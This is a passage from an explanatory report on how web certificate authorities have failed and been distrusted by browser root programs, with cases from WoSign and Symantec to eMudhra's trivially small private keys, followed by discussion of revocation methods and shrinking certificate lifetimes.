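CNNIC had also been warned. In 2012 the American CA Trustwave disclosed that it had sold a customer an intermediate certificate for monitoring encrypted traffic. *Authcoin* (2016), a paper that proposes a decentralised alternative to CAs, reports that a confidentiality agreement kept the customer's name secret. Trustwave revoked the certificate and browsers continued to trust the company, but Mozilla then told every CA that it would not tolerate the practice again.

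### WoSign lied about its dates and its ownership

From 1 January 2016, the Baseline Requirements banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that researchers expected attackers to break. Some customers still wanted these certificates because old equipment, such as payment terminals, could not read anything newer. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept issuing them after the ban and backdated them to December 2015.

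In June 2015 a system administrator at a Florida university found that the certificate authority WoSign would issue a certificate for a whole domain to anyone who controlled one subdomain. He proved it by getting a certificate for github.com, where he controlled only his own user page. WoSign fixed the fault and revoked that certificate, but it did not tell Mozilla. It also did not revoke a certificate he had obtained the same way for his university's main domain. About a year later he noticed that this certificate was still valid and told Google.

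In August 2016 Mozilla opened a public discussion of WoSign's conduct, and researchers, competitors and browser staff added what they knew. They compared the dates written in certificates with other evidence of when the certificates had first appeared, and dozens looked backdated. One, dated December 2015, belonged to an Australian payments company that did not start using it until June 2016.

That certificate came from StartCom, the Israeli CA whose founder had exposed Comodo's reseller in 2008. Company records showed that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom in November 2015. Root programs require CAs to tell them about a change of owner. Serrano, Hadan and Camp cite the sale as a breach of Microsoft's version of the rule in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*. According to Mozilla, representatives of both companies denied the backdating and the purchase until the evidence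 was too strong to dispute.

Mozilla then refused any WoSign or StartCom certificate dated after 21 October 2016, and Apple and Google took similar action. The cutoff spared existing customers, but it relied on dates that the CAs set themselves, and WoSign had already falsified some. Mozilla therefore warned that it would remove both companies' roots at once if it found any more backdating. StartCom never recovered and stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

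### Several hundred smaller failures

These scandals are a tiny part of the record. Serrano and colleagues examined more than 1,300 entries in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker for software faults and complaints about CAs, and kept the 348 that showed a clear failure by a CA or somebody working with one. They added 31 cases from browser makers' blogs, CAs' own disclosures and academic or industry work, for a total of 379. All but one occurred between 2008 and February 2019.

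For each incident they recorded the type, the cause, the year, the organisation at fault, the root above it and whether the CA had reported itself. The types ranged from badly filled fields and keys that were too short to misleading audit reports and certificates that may have gone to impostors. The causes included:

- bugs in the CA's software
- rules that the CA had misread or did not know about
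- deliberate choices, such as a business model that put sales ahead of the rules
- operational errors

Knowing the cause of a failure helps in choosing a remedy. A CA can prevent many bugs with better testing, but one that breaks a rule because doing so is profitable will probably stop only when it becomes unprofitable.

DigiCert's roots had the most incidents, followed by Comodo's and Symantec's. The ten worst roots had nearly as many incidents as the other 67 combined. Among organisations counted separately from the roots above them, three of the four with the most incidents (StartCom, WoSign and the Venezuelan CA PROCERT) were already no longer trusted by browsers.

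The ranking is a poor measure of carelessness. A large root CA is responsible for many intermediates and resellers, so it has more chances to appear. Volume alone does not explain the order, since Let's Encrypt had about seven times as many unexpired certificates as DigiCert in March 2019 and was not in the top three. More importantly, each entry counts once, however many certificates it involves and whatever harm they do, so a break-in like DigiNotar's has the same weight as a batch of certificates with a misspelt field.

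The sample also has gaps. It contains no incidents from 2002 to 2007. It is hard to believe that every CA was faultless for six years, so almost certainly nobody was keeping a public record. The sample relies heavily on Mozilla's tracker, so it probably misses many failures by CAs that only Microsoft accepts. It also leaves out cases where people disagreed about whether the CA was at fault.

Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) later collected a much larger set of 597 incident reports from Bugzilla, in a study that runs to December 2021. If the two teams used similar criteria, Mozilla's tracker gained about 250 incidents in under three years, after gaining 348 in the previous eleven. A rising count can be a sign that reporting is working, and worse behaviour is probably not the main reason for this rise. Root programs had come to expect a public report on even trivial faults, and earlier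 research that Serrano and colleagues cite had found a steep fall in the rate of faulty certificates.

### Do outsiders find the serious cases?

The cases above support only part of the claim, common among people who follow the Web PKI, that outsiders find the serious failures while auditors and the CAs themselves miss them.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | Time until the public knew |
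|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo's reseller | Comodo | Hours | About a week |
| Break-in at DigiNotar | DigiNotar's staff | One month | Ten weeks |
| Interception in Iran | A Gmail user, through Chrome | Three and a half weeks | The same day |
| CNNIC and MCS Holdings | Google, through Chrome | About a day | About four days |
| WoSign's backdating | Mozilla and outside researchers | About eight months | Almost at once |
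| WoSign's purchase of StartCom | Outside researchers | About ten months | Almost at once |

Auditors were not the first to find any of these failures. The firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's security confirmed the break-in only after DigiNotar's own staff had raised the alarm. In seven of the 379 incidents that Serrano and colleagues collected, the auditor was the main offender.

The claim is less fair to the CAs. Comodo caught its own problem faster than any outsider could have, and Trustwave came forward on its own. DigiNotar's staff also found the break-in before anyone outside did, but the company failed because it missed the most dangerous certificate and then kept quiet, so outsiders had to expose the break-in. Self-detection wasn't the issue at WoSign, because the company knew what it was doing.

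A duty to report incidents therefore works best on companies that are already fairly honest. Under New York's rules, an AI developer that behaved like Comodo would probably report an incident, but one that behaved like DigiNotar might not. Because the reports are confidential, the public could not compare them with what it observed itself.

The answer depends heavily on which cases one counts. CAs file many of the reports on minor faults themselves, so counting Bugzilla entries would make them look vigilant. A list of famous scandals suggests that they miss most of their own faults, partly because a CA that finds, fixes and reports a fault seldom becomes famous. Auditors may also get too little credit, since a fault that an auditor finds can reach the tracker as the CA's own report. A fair test would compare only failures of similar severity, and there are too few severe failures to give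 firm percentages.

Later cases follow the same mixed pattern. Outsiders reported problems at Symantec and TrustCor, and an outside researcher found the false certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service in 2025 after Cloudflare's own alerts had missed them, as Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (2026) recounts.

Another bias arises because Chrome's pinning in those years protected mainly Google's own sites, so an attacker who impersonated Google ran a much greater risk of discovery than one who impersonated a bank. Google also discovered false certificates connected to the Turkish CA TURKTRUST and the French government agency ANSSI, and these too covered Google's domains. Attacks on other sites may have gone unnoticed. Fox-IT found that browsers had queried DigiNotar's status server about several other certificates that nobody has located, two of them more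 than 200 times each. The queries may have come from the intruder's own tests or from small interceptions that no browser flagged.

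## Who can remove a certificate authority, and on what grounds?

When a CA's failure comes to light, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide, under their own policies, whether their software will go on accepting that CA. No court or treaty body makes the decision. Once one company acts, the others usually follow, though sometimes on a different date. A removed CA could in principle sue, but none of those described below got back into a root store by suing.

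### From an incident report to a removal date

Most removals begin with an incident report. The policy that Google Chrome enforces requires a CA that breaks a rule to publish one in Bugzilla "regardless of perceived impact". The report gives a timeline, the affected certificates, the cause and a dated list of repairs. For many faults, the CA must also revoke the certificates within days, and if it misses that deadline, it must file a second report about the delay.

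Anyone can then question the CA, and researchers, competitors and browser staff do so under the report or on public mailing lists. The root programs expect candid answers. Google can also question the CA directly, normally giving it 14 days to reply, and can order an extra audit. If failures accumulate, a root program may ask for a broader improvement plan. If the plan doesn't convince the program's staff, they publish their decision and the date it takes effect.

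A CA cannot negotiate an exemption beforehand. In October 2024 the Chrome Root Program (2024) reminded CAs that it has no authority to grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements and does not promise particular outcomes. There is also no fixed scale of penalties, so a CA that reports a fault cannot be sure what consequences will follow.

### Penalties from mild to severe

Root programs can do much less than remove a CA outright. They have used at least five measures, from the mildest to the most severe:

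| Measure | Certificates that stop working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on names | Those for sites outside the permitted domains | The French agency ANSSI, which Google confined to French domains in 2013 |
| Extra conditions | New ones that do not meet the conditions | Symantec, from 2016 |
| Cutoff date | Those issued after the date | Entrust, 2024 |
| Phased removal | All of them, in stages | Symantec, 2018 |
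| Immediate block | All of them, at once | DigiNotar, 2011 |

Google now usually removes a CA by setting a cutoff date. Certificates issued before that date work until they expire, and Google removes the root once none are left. This method requires an issue date that the CA cannot falsify, as WoSign did. Chrome therefore ignores the date the CA wrote and uses the earliest timestamp from the public logs, which a log's operator signs when a CA submits a certificate. To backdate a certificate, a CA would need the log operator's help.

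A cutoff does not stop an attacker who already holds a certificate or a CA's key. For such cases, Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome, has a *Certificate Blocklist* that identifies individual certificates and keys the browser must reject. Google has also acted against eight intermediates of the Indian CA eMudhra after their private keys were compromised.

Organisations can override a cutoff on their own computers by installing the CA's root certificate. This helps companies that run internal websites, but the operator of a public website cannot ask every visitor to do the same.

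### Symantec and the 30,000 certificates

Symantec had bought several of the oldest CA brands, including VeriSign and Thawte, and in January 2015 it accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates. Later that year Google discovered certificates for google.com that it had never requested, as Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates* recounts. Symantec said they were internal tests. In an explanation that Mozilla reproduced, the company admitted that some quality-assurance staff could order certificates through old tools without review, and that the employees who should have checked such requests sometimes skipped steps for colleagues. Google decided that, from June 2016, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they appeared in the public logs.

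In January 2017 a researcher posted another batch of suspicious certificates on a Mozilla forum. Symantec at first put the number at 127, but by March, after several rounds of questions, the count had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. At least four outside organisations could issue certificates through Symantec's systems. Google said Symantec had not supervised them properly and had not promptly disclosed what it knew about their lapses.

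Symantec replied the next day in a statement reprinted in the blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*. The company called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and insisted that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had caused "no consumer harm". It also complained that Google had singled it out although several CAs were involved, and pointed out that it had dismissed the partner responsible and closed the partner scheme.

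Symantec counted certificates it had identified as faulty, while Google counted certificates from partners whose checks nobody could rely on. Symantec's figure is the better measure of proven error, but Google's is more useful for deciding whether to trust the company, because Symantec could not show that the other certificates in Google's count were sound.

Google first planned to restrict Symantec's certificates gradually. Blocking them all at once would have made so many sites fail that users might have learned to ignore warnings, and many people would have blamed the browser. Over successive releases, Chrome would lower the maximum lifetime it accepted for a Symantec certificate from 33 months to nine. For at least a year, it would also stop displaying the verified company names in Symantec's most expensive certificates.

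Website owners found the plan confusing. One developer pointed out that it was gradual only for Google, since a person with a single site would see it break on one day. He suggested increasingly serious warnings instead. Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who wrote the proposal, replied that while the warnings ran, browsers would keep sending private data, such as login cookies, over connections that might not be safe. A former StartCom customer complained that Google was again hurting innocent website owners to punish a CA.

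Mozilla joined the negotiations over Symantec. Writing for Mozilla in May, Gerv (2017) invited the public to propose further demands on the company, but asked for an explanation of why each was "necessary and proportionate". Mozilla also published the allegations against Symantec and struck out three for lack of evidence.

The final plan had fewer dates, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out in September:

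- After 1 December 2017, Chrome would not accept new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
- In April 2018, it would reject those issued before June 2016.
- In October 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the certificates from before June 2016 as the most at risk. Symantec had issued them before Google made logging compulsory, so outsiders had the least chance of checking them. Firefox followed a similar timetable, which Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* attributes to a consensus among several browser makers.

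Google had expected Symantec to hire an independent company to issue its certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert for the job and then sold it the whole certificate business for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Users were probably safer under the new owner. But the removal was a milder punishment than it looks, because Symantec could still sell its customer base.

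### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Entrust, another long-established American CA, lost its place over many smaller failures. In explaining the decision, Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, lists nine kinds of failure and links to examples of each. Entrust had knowingly broken some of the Baseline Requirements, reported incidents late, blamed others and failed to keep its promises. In one case it left a required link out of about 26,000 certificates and at first declined to revoke them. Dickson does not allege that any attacker obtained a certificate.

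A root program cannot see inside a CA, so the way the company handles small faults is some of the best evidence the program has. If a CA can't or won't replace 26,000 certificates on time when little is at stake, there is reason to doubt that it could after a break-in. That doubt can justify ending a CA's business over a fault as small as a missing link, though doing so may seem extreme.

Entrust had two chances to present an improvement plan. Google judged the second plan only "superficially improved" and too similar to promises that the company had broken over the previous six years. The notice did not rule out Entrust regaining trust one day. In September Google (2024) postponed the cutoff to 11 November to coincide with a major Chrome release. Mozilla and Apple set their own cutoffs for the same month. Entrust arranged for another CA to issue certificates for its customers, and in early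 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

Google gave far less detail about its next two removals. On 30 May 2025 it announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites "a pattern of compliance failures", broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress, but identifies no incidents. Readers could search Bugzilla for the two companies' reports but would have to guess which ones had mattered. The official notice, Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), warned that further lapses could bring faster removal or limits on names.

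Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) defends the decision, arguing that such removals follow repeated failures to find the real cause of a fault, learn from it and carry out promised repairs. Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog, founded Google's own CA, so he isn't a neutral judge. His account is plausible as a general description, but it doesn't establish what these two companies did. Not every program copied Google's decision. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* still lists a Netlock root among those that Firefox will stop accepting for websites in April 2027, and gives the root's age as the reason.

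### Suspicion without a false certificate

Mozilla has also turned away CAs because of who they were. DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi, applied to join Mozilla's root store in 2017. It could already issue certificates that browsers accepted, because QuoVadis, an established CA, had signed its intermediate certificates. In January 2019 Reuters reported that DarkMatter had employed former American intelligence operatives in a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates whose targets included journalists and human rights activists.

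Nobody showed that DarkMatter had issued a certificate for spying. The company denied the reports, pointed to its clean audits and argued that Mozilla was relying on unproven press articles. It also moved the CA into a separate company, DigitalTrust. Critics who examined its certificates found that the serial numbers contained 63 random bits instead of the required 64, but a default setting in widely used software had caused the same fault at much larger CAs, including Google's and Apple's.

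In July 2019 Mozilla rejected the application and blocked the intermediates, and Google blocked them soon afterwards. Mozilla considered the reporting credible and the risk to users too great, and DigitalTrust still had the same ultimate owner.

TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, was already in the root stores. In November 2022 the academic researchers Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman reported that TrustCor had shared corporate officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had paid app developers to include code that secretly collected users' data. A test version of TrustCor's encrypted email service contained that code. The researchers and the *Washington Post* also traced links to Packet Forensics, an American firm that had sold interception equipment to government agencies.

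TrustCor replied that it had never helped a government spy, that the companies were separate and that it had not misissued certificates. The researchers also said they had no evidence of misissuance. But Mozilla was not satisfied with the company's answers about its ownership and email service. About three weeks after the researchers' post, Mozilla set a cutoff of 30 November. Microsoft had already imposed its own, and TrustCor complained that it had received no warning. Google then removed TrustCor from Chrome.

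Root programs have a good reason to act before there is proof. A spy agency would need only a few false certificates, aimed at a few people, so evidence might appear only after someone had been harmed. But acting without proof risks guilt by association. Several governments openly run CAs that browsers accept, and no root program has published an exact test for how close to an intelligence service a company may be. The CAs that root programs have acted against were not all from countries at odds with the West, since TrustCor's alleged ties were to an American contractor.

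Neither company had many customers, which made the decisions easier. A root program that weighs value against risk may remove a small CA on suspicion alone but will negotiate for months with one as large as Symantec.

### Removals without fault

Google and Mozilla retire a root from website use because of age alone once its key is about 15 years old, a rule they are phasing in until 2029. Mozilla argues that old roots often predate current requirements, such as the 2012 rule that an auditor must witness the creation of a root key, and that regular replacement prepares everyone for the failure of a cryptographic algorithm. A new root takes two or three years to enter the main root stores and customers need time to move, so a 15-year limit leaves about ten years of use.

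The age limit applies to the largest companies too. Mozilla stopped trusting 14 roots for websites in 2026, including three of DigiCert's, and 19 more are due to follow in April 2027. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists the affected roots for software developers, with a column for replacements. If a CA has planned ahead, retiring a root is routine work that its customers may not notice.

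Google also wants every root in Chrome's store to serve websites only. Many older roots support certificates for email, smart cards or electronic timestamps as well, and Google has been phasing these roots out since 15 June 2026. This doesn't imply misconduct by the CA, but a CA that ignores the deadline breaks Chrome's policy.

On 10 July 2026 Google told the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that it was in breach of a rule and set a cutoff of 30 September. *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company's public incident report, gives an unusually frank timeline. Google had sent the company a draft of the rule in November 2024 and asked for comments. The company did not reply to that request or to two later messages, but it confirmed in March 2025 and again in February 2026 that it had read the policy and intended to comply.

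Firmaprofesional did not contest the decision. It moved its website certificates to DigiCert by the end of August, leaving 948 of its own unexpired, and decided to ask browser makers to remove the root in October. Mozilla would have retired the root six months later because of its age.

The seven intermediates that caused the breach stayed in use for other services. A commenter objected that Firmaprofesional was allowing its violation "to time out" when it could have issued compliant replacements and revoked the old intermediates. The commenter asked Google whether accepting a phase-out excused a CA from fixing the problem, and whether the breach would count against the company if it reapplied. By mid-September Firmaprofesional was still reviewing the questions about revocation. If a departing CA doesn't have to fix a breach and the breach won't count against it when it reapplies, it has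 little reason to obey the rules in its last months.

### P-256 keys

Google announced the biggest removal not based on any wrongdoing by a CA on 3 December 2026, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA P-256, a popular key type with short signatures that are quick to check. The rule applies to every key above the website's own in the certificate chain, regardless of when the CA issued the certificate.

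*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports 340 CA certificates with such keys. They belong to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program, and about a quarter of the web's unexpired certificates depend on them. *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of those dependent certificates will expire before the deadline. The main danger is therefore that a website's software will automatically renew its certificate from the same intermediate.

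The notice period is 102 days, whereas Google (2015) gave just over a year's warning of the final block when browser makers abandoned SHA-1. Researchers had also discussed SHA-1's weaknesses openly for a decade, but this time Google cited only "increased urgency". A day earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. American agencies also said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use. Neither statement named an algorithm, as Hurst notes, so CAs have to replace their keys because of evidence they cannot examine.

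The other programs have responded differently. Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February and in its Edge browser on 15 March. Mozilla has warned that at least one widely used method may be "within reach of well-resourced state actors", but it has not set a deadline and wants to talk to the affected CAs first.

Google's own CA has the most work to do, because it accounts for about two thirds of the affected certificates and all nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. This makes it hard to see the decision as an attack on competitors. The harm to any one company is also limited, because a CA can stay on the list if it moves to a stronger key in time.

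### Should there be an appeal?

Google can end a CA's website business without a hearing, whereas New York's AI office must hold one before it can even fine a developer. The same Google team writes Chrome's policy, investigates breaches, decides whether a CA broke the policy and chooses the penalty. Google also runs a CA itself. When a CA is removed, its customers have to replace their certificates even if they did nothing wrong. A court could normally review the decisions of a government agency with such powers.

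Defenders of the system answer that its reasons and evidence are public. That was largely true for Symantec and Entrust, where anyone could check Google's accusations against the incident reports, but much less true for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Disclosure also varies among the programs. In 2017 Sleevi noted that neither Microsoft nor Apple publicly announced changes in trust before making them.

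CAs can influence a rule before it takes effect. Google circulates drafts and, according to its policy's change history, made revisions in 2024 in response to CAs' comments. Firmaprofesional had two opportunities to comment and used neither. The gap in due process comes later, when Google applies a rule to one company.

A second defence is that several programs decide separately, so one program's mistake need not shut a CA out everywhere. Netlock's place on Mozilla's schedule partly supports this. But the programs have strong reasons to agree. In July 2017, Gerv (2017) explained that Mozilla could remove Symantec's certificates earlier than Google, but would then be the first to risk breaking websites. Mozilla would accept Google's date unless somebody made a case for another. A CA that Chrome removes loses most of its market, whatever the other programs decide.

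The best argument against appeals is that delay harms users. This is decisive in a case like DigiNotar's, where every hour mattered, but much weaker for Entrust. Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months, then postponed the cutoff to suit a release schedule. An independent reviewer could have examined the evidence in that time without putting anyone at additional risk.

A reviewer could have the power to demand specific reasons for a CA's removal and publish an opinion on them. Even this limited power would have been a considerable improvement for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. If the reviewer could also reinstate a CA, a browser maker would have to expose its users to a company it considered unsafe.

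## Why does a removal not reach everyone who relied on the authority?

A root program can change what its own browser accepts, sometimes within hours, but not the copies of its list that other organisations have built into programming tools, servers and household devices. Those products may keep accepting a CA's certificates long after the browsers have dropped it. The clearest recent example is eMudhra, an Indian CA that decided to leave the business in October 2026 after a researcher discovered that anyone could work out eight of its private keys.

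### Eight keys that anyone could work out

eMudhra is a digital-identity company in Bengaluru. When it applied to join Mozilla's list in 2018, it cited its work for India's tax authorities and army, according to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. In April 2025 it held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates new keys, and made eight intermediates. Six were for website certificates and two for certificates that software makers use to sign their programs. In May Sectigo cross-signed all eight, so software could trace them either to eMudhra's own root or to an old and widely accepted root of Sectigo's.

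In certificates of this type, the private key is a whole number, d. The public key is d × G, where G is a point on a curve that everyone knows and the multiplication means adding up d copies of G by the curve's own rules. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody has a practical way to get from the result back to d if d is a random number of about 116 digits, as it should be. eMudhra's private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each fits into a single byte, which leaves only 255 possible values, so finding the key that was 4 takes two steps:

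1. Compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, up to 255 × G at most.
2. Compare each result with the public key in the certificate. The fourth one matches, so d = 4.

In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight keys on a laptop in under a second. He points out that a key is normally stolen by a particular person at a particular time, but anyone who looked at these certificates in the previous 17 months could have calculated the keys without leaving a trace.

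The certificates looked normal because 4 × G is a valid point on the curve and passes every format check. The industry's usual checking tools did not test for elliptic-curve private keys this small, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. A broader test could have caught the fault in 2025. Within an hour of learning about the keys, Google ran one on every CA certificate that Chrome trusts and found no other weak keys of known types.

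Sectigo had found a problem with the same six website intermediates a few weeks after eMudhra created them. Mozilla's public incident ticket, *eMudhra* (2025), records that eMudhra had signed their revocation lists with the wrong keys. Sectigo's first warning went into an email quarantine, and eMudhra acted only on the second. The company then automated the signing of the lists, but its report did not examine how it had made the keys. Mozilla's tracker shows that an earlier warning was also delayed. In August 2024 a researcher reported four compromised website certificates, and a support team took about 11 hours to pass the message on.

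On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne reported the weak keys to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and signed a short message with each of the eight private keys as proof. Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a guide that a Mozilla engineer set up. The public logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates, so people using a browser that requires logging were safe even before the blocks.

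### eMudhra leaves the market

eMudhra gave several versions of the cause. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes a comment on Mozilla's tracker that blames the script used at that day's key ceremony. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026) has staff using weaker keys by mistake. In IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026), a flaw in the company's system created weak keys alongside the strong ones it had intended to make. One faulty script could account for all three versions, but none of them explains how a script came to choose numbers as small as 4. The company has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

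On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the global market for website certificates. That business brought in about 1 per cent of the company's revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The chairman said eMudhra had handled the problem diligently and revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of discovering it.

The company was slower to answer questions. Mozilla sent a list on 20 October and asked for a first reply within a day, but three days later it had received none. eMudhra blamed the delay on attention from investors, customers and social media, but Google did not accept this as a reason. The company also argued, correctly, that the shared reporting rules gave it 14 days to file a full report. However, a root program deciding whether a CA's other keys are safe can't wait two weeks, and a company leaving the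 market has little to gain by answering quickly.

In late October, Google removed the root above the weak intermediates from Chrome's list but at first kept eMudhra's other root. It then set a cutoff of 16 November for new certificates under that root too. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* reports that the company revoked eight more intermediates in November because it could not document safe handling of their private keys. Google's caution therefore looks justified, although nobody has shown that the additional keys were weak.

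### Software with its own copy of the list

Software other than browsers also relies on certificates to fetch updates, download code and send data to other programs. According to Helme, most of these programs read the trusted roots from a file on the disk, do not check for revocation unless someone configures them to, and do not check the public logs. eMudhra and Sectigo had revoked the intermediates, but this had no effect on such programs.

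An attacker would still have needed to redirect the victim's traffic, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network. The attacker could then have impersonated a download site and supplied malicious code to any installer that trusts whatever arrives over an encrypted connection. The automated systems that companies use to build software are especially attractive targets because they often hold passwords for the company's cloud accounts. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but for software other than browsers, no record exists that would rule it out.

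Developers ship their own copy of the list because a program may have to run on an old computer whose operating system has an outdated list, or on a small device that has none. The copy starts to go out of date as soon as it ships. Containers package a program with the parts of the operating system it needs, including the list. Updating the computer does not update the list inside a container, so somebody has to rebuild the container.

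The maintainers of these other lists got a private warning on 19 October, a day before the public announcement. The Mozilla engineer's guide lists at least 21 packages that each needed a separate update, including several versions of Linux and widely used tools for the programming languages Python, Go and Rust. Most had a fix within days. But a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it, and many devices have no one maintaining them.

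Apple's response shows that the delay can vary widely even on a single computer. Safari checks certificates through Apple's security software, which receives new blocks automatically, but tools such as git, which developers use to download code, read a separate file of root certificates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* confirms that, for roots in this file, these tools don't check Apple's block or whether a certificate has been revoked. Git could therefore still accept the weak intermediates for about three weeks after Safari on the same Mac began to reject them.

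Administrators who did not want to wait could delete eMudhra's root from the file by hand. But this left the path through Sectigo's root open, and Apple warned that deleting that root as well could stop the tools from reaching legitimate websites. macOS 27.2, released on 26 October, then restored the deleted roots.

*Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (Oakley, 2026) gives the dates of Apple's later fixes, which are in the last three rows of this table.

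| Software | When it stopped accepting the weak intermediates |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | 17 October |
| Safari, Mail and other apps that use Apple's security software | 19 October |
| Windows and Edge | 20 October |
| Windows devices that do not receive automatic list updates | When someone installs the update of 26 October |
| Command-line tools on macOS 15, 26 and 27 | With the update of 9 November |
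| The same tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | From 20 November |
| The same tools on macOS 10.14 and earlier | Only if the owner edits the file |

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go language, predicted a bigger clean-up than the one after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of web servers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his remarks, which mention a "very, very long tail" of household devices, containers and forgotten Linux machines. He may be right about the number of machines, but the danger to each is probably smaller, because an attacker could exploit Heartbleed from anywhere on the internet without redirecting anyone's traffic.

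### How revocation reaches a browser

A CA can revoke a certificate in minutes, but it has no connection to the people who might encounter that certificate. Browsers and CAs have tried three ways to notify them of revocations.

The oldest way to announce revoked certificates is a published list. The CA signs a file of their serial numbers and puts it on a server, where any program can download it. A large CA's list can be many megabytes, and downloading it before opening a page makes the page load slowly, so most browsers stopped fetching these lists themselves.

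The second method, OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol), is the kind of live check that browsers made with DigiNotar's status server. The browser must decide what to do if no answer comes. If it refuses to connect, a fault at one CA's server makes all of that CA's customers' sites unreachable. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page might also fail, because the network blocks all other traffic, including the check, until the guest has logged in. Browsers that made these checks therefore normally treated the certificate as good when no answer came.

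That choice defeats the check when it is most needed, because an attacker who can redirect the victim's traffic can also block the query to the CA. Live checks also reduce privacy, since they tell the CA which sites a person visits. Chrome dropped them for most certificates in 2012, and Let's Encrypt shut down its status servers in August 2025.

In the third method, the browser maker collects revocations in advance and sends them to every copy of its browser in the background. The browser checks this local data, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking an online revocation check during an attack. Chrome's version, CRLSets, is small and mainly for emergencies. Mozilla introduced OneCRL in 2015 to block intermediate certificates. Its newer system, CRLite, compresses the revocations of ordinary website certificates enough that Firefox can keep them all up to date with a few hundred kilobytes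 of data a day.

Pushed lists worked well against the eMudhra keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's block identified the public keys instead of individual certificates. One entry therefore covered both eMudhra's and Sectigo's certificates for the same key, and users did not have to restart the browser. But a browser maker can push a list only to software that it controls or that was built to read the list, which excludes git.

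### Why certificates are getting shorter lives

A certificate expires whether or not any message reaches the software relying on it. Almost all software, including the command-line tools that ignore revocation, checks a certificate's expiry date against its own clock. If the CA issues no replacement, the certificate stops working in that software without further action, and an attacker cannot extend its life by blocking traffic.

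This is the main reason why browser makers have pushed for shorter certificates. Until 2015 a website certificate could last for five years. The CA/Browser Forum voted in April 2025 to bring the limit down in stages:

| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

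The last figure allows for a 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day, so a site can renew monthly and still have about two weeks to fix a failed renewal. The Forum is also cutting how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Otherwise, when a domain changes hands, the former owner may still hold a valid certificate for it.

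If a thief steals a website's private key at a random moment in the certificate's life, the key stays useful for half that life on average. Shortening the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 reduces that average from 199 days to less than 24, even if no program ever learns of the theft.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also speed up the removal of a CA through a cutoff date. A certificate that eMudhra issued under its second root on 16 November 2026 could last until early June 2027. With a 47-day limit, the last certificate would expire at the start of January 2027.

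The new limits would not have solved the eMudhra problem, because they apply to website certificates, not to intermediates, which usually last for years. Anyone with an intermediate's private key can sign a new website certificate every day, or sign one that lasts ten years to use against tools that don't enforce the maximum. Those tools remain exposed until the intermediate expires or somebody updates their list.

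Shorter certificate lifetimes also burden website owners, who will have to renew about eight times a year instead of once. In practice, this requires software that renews automatically, and if that software fails unnoticed, the site goes down within weeks. Owners also become more dependent on their CA, since they have less time to find another if it has a long outage or is removed from the list.

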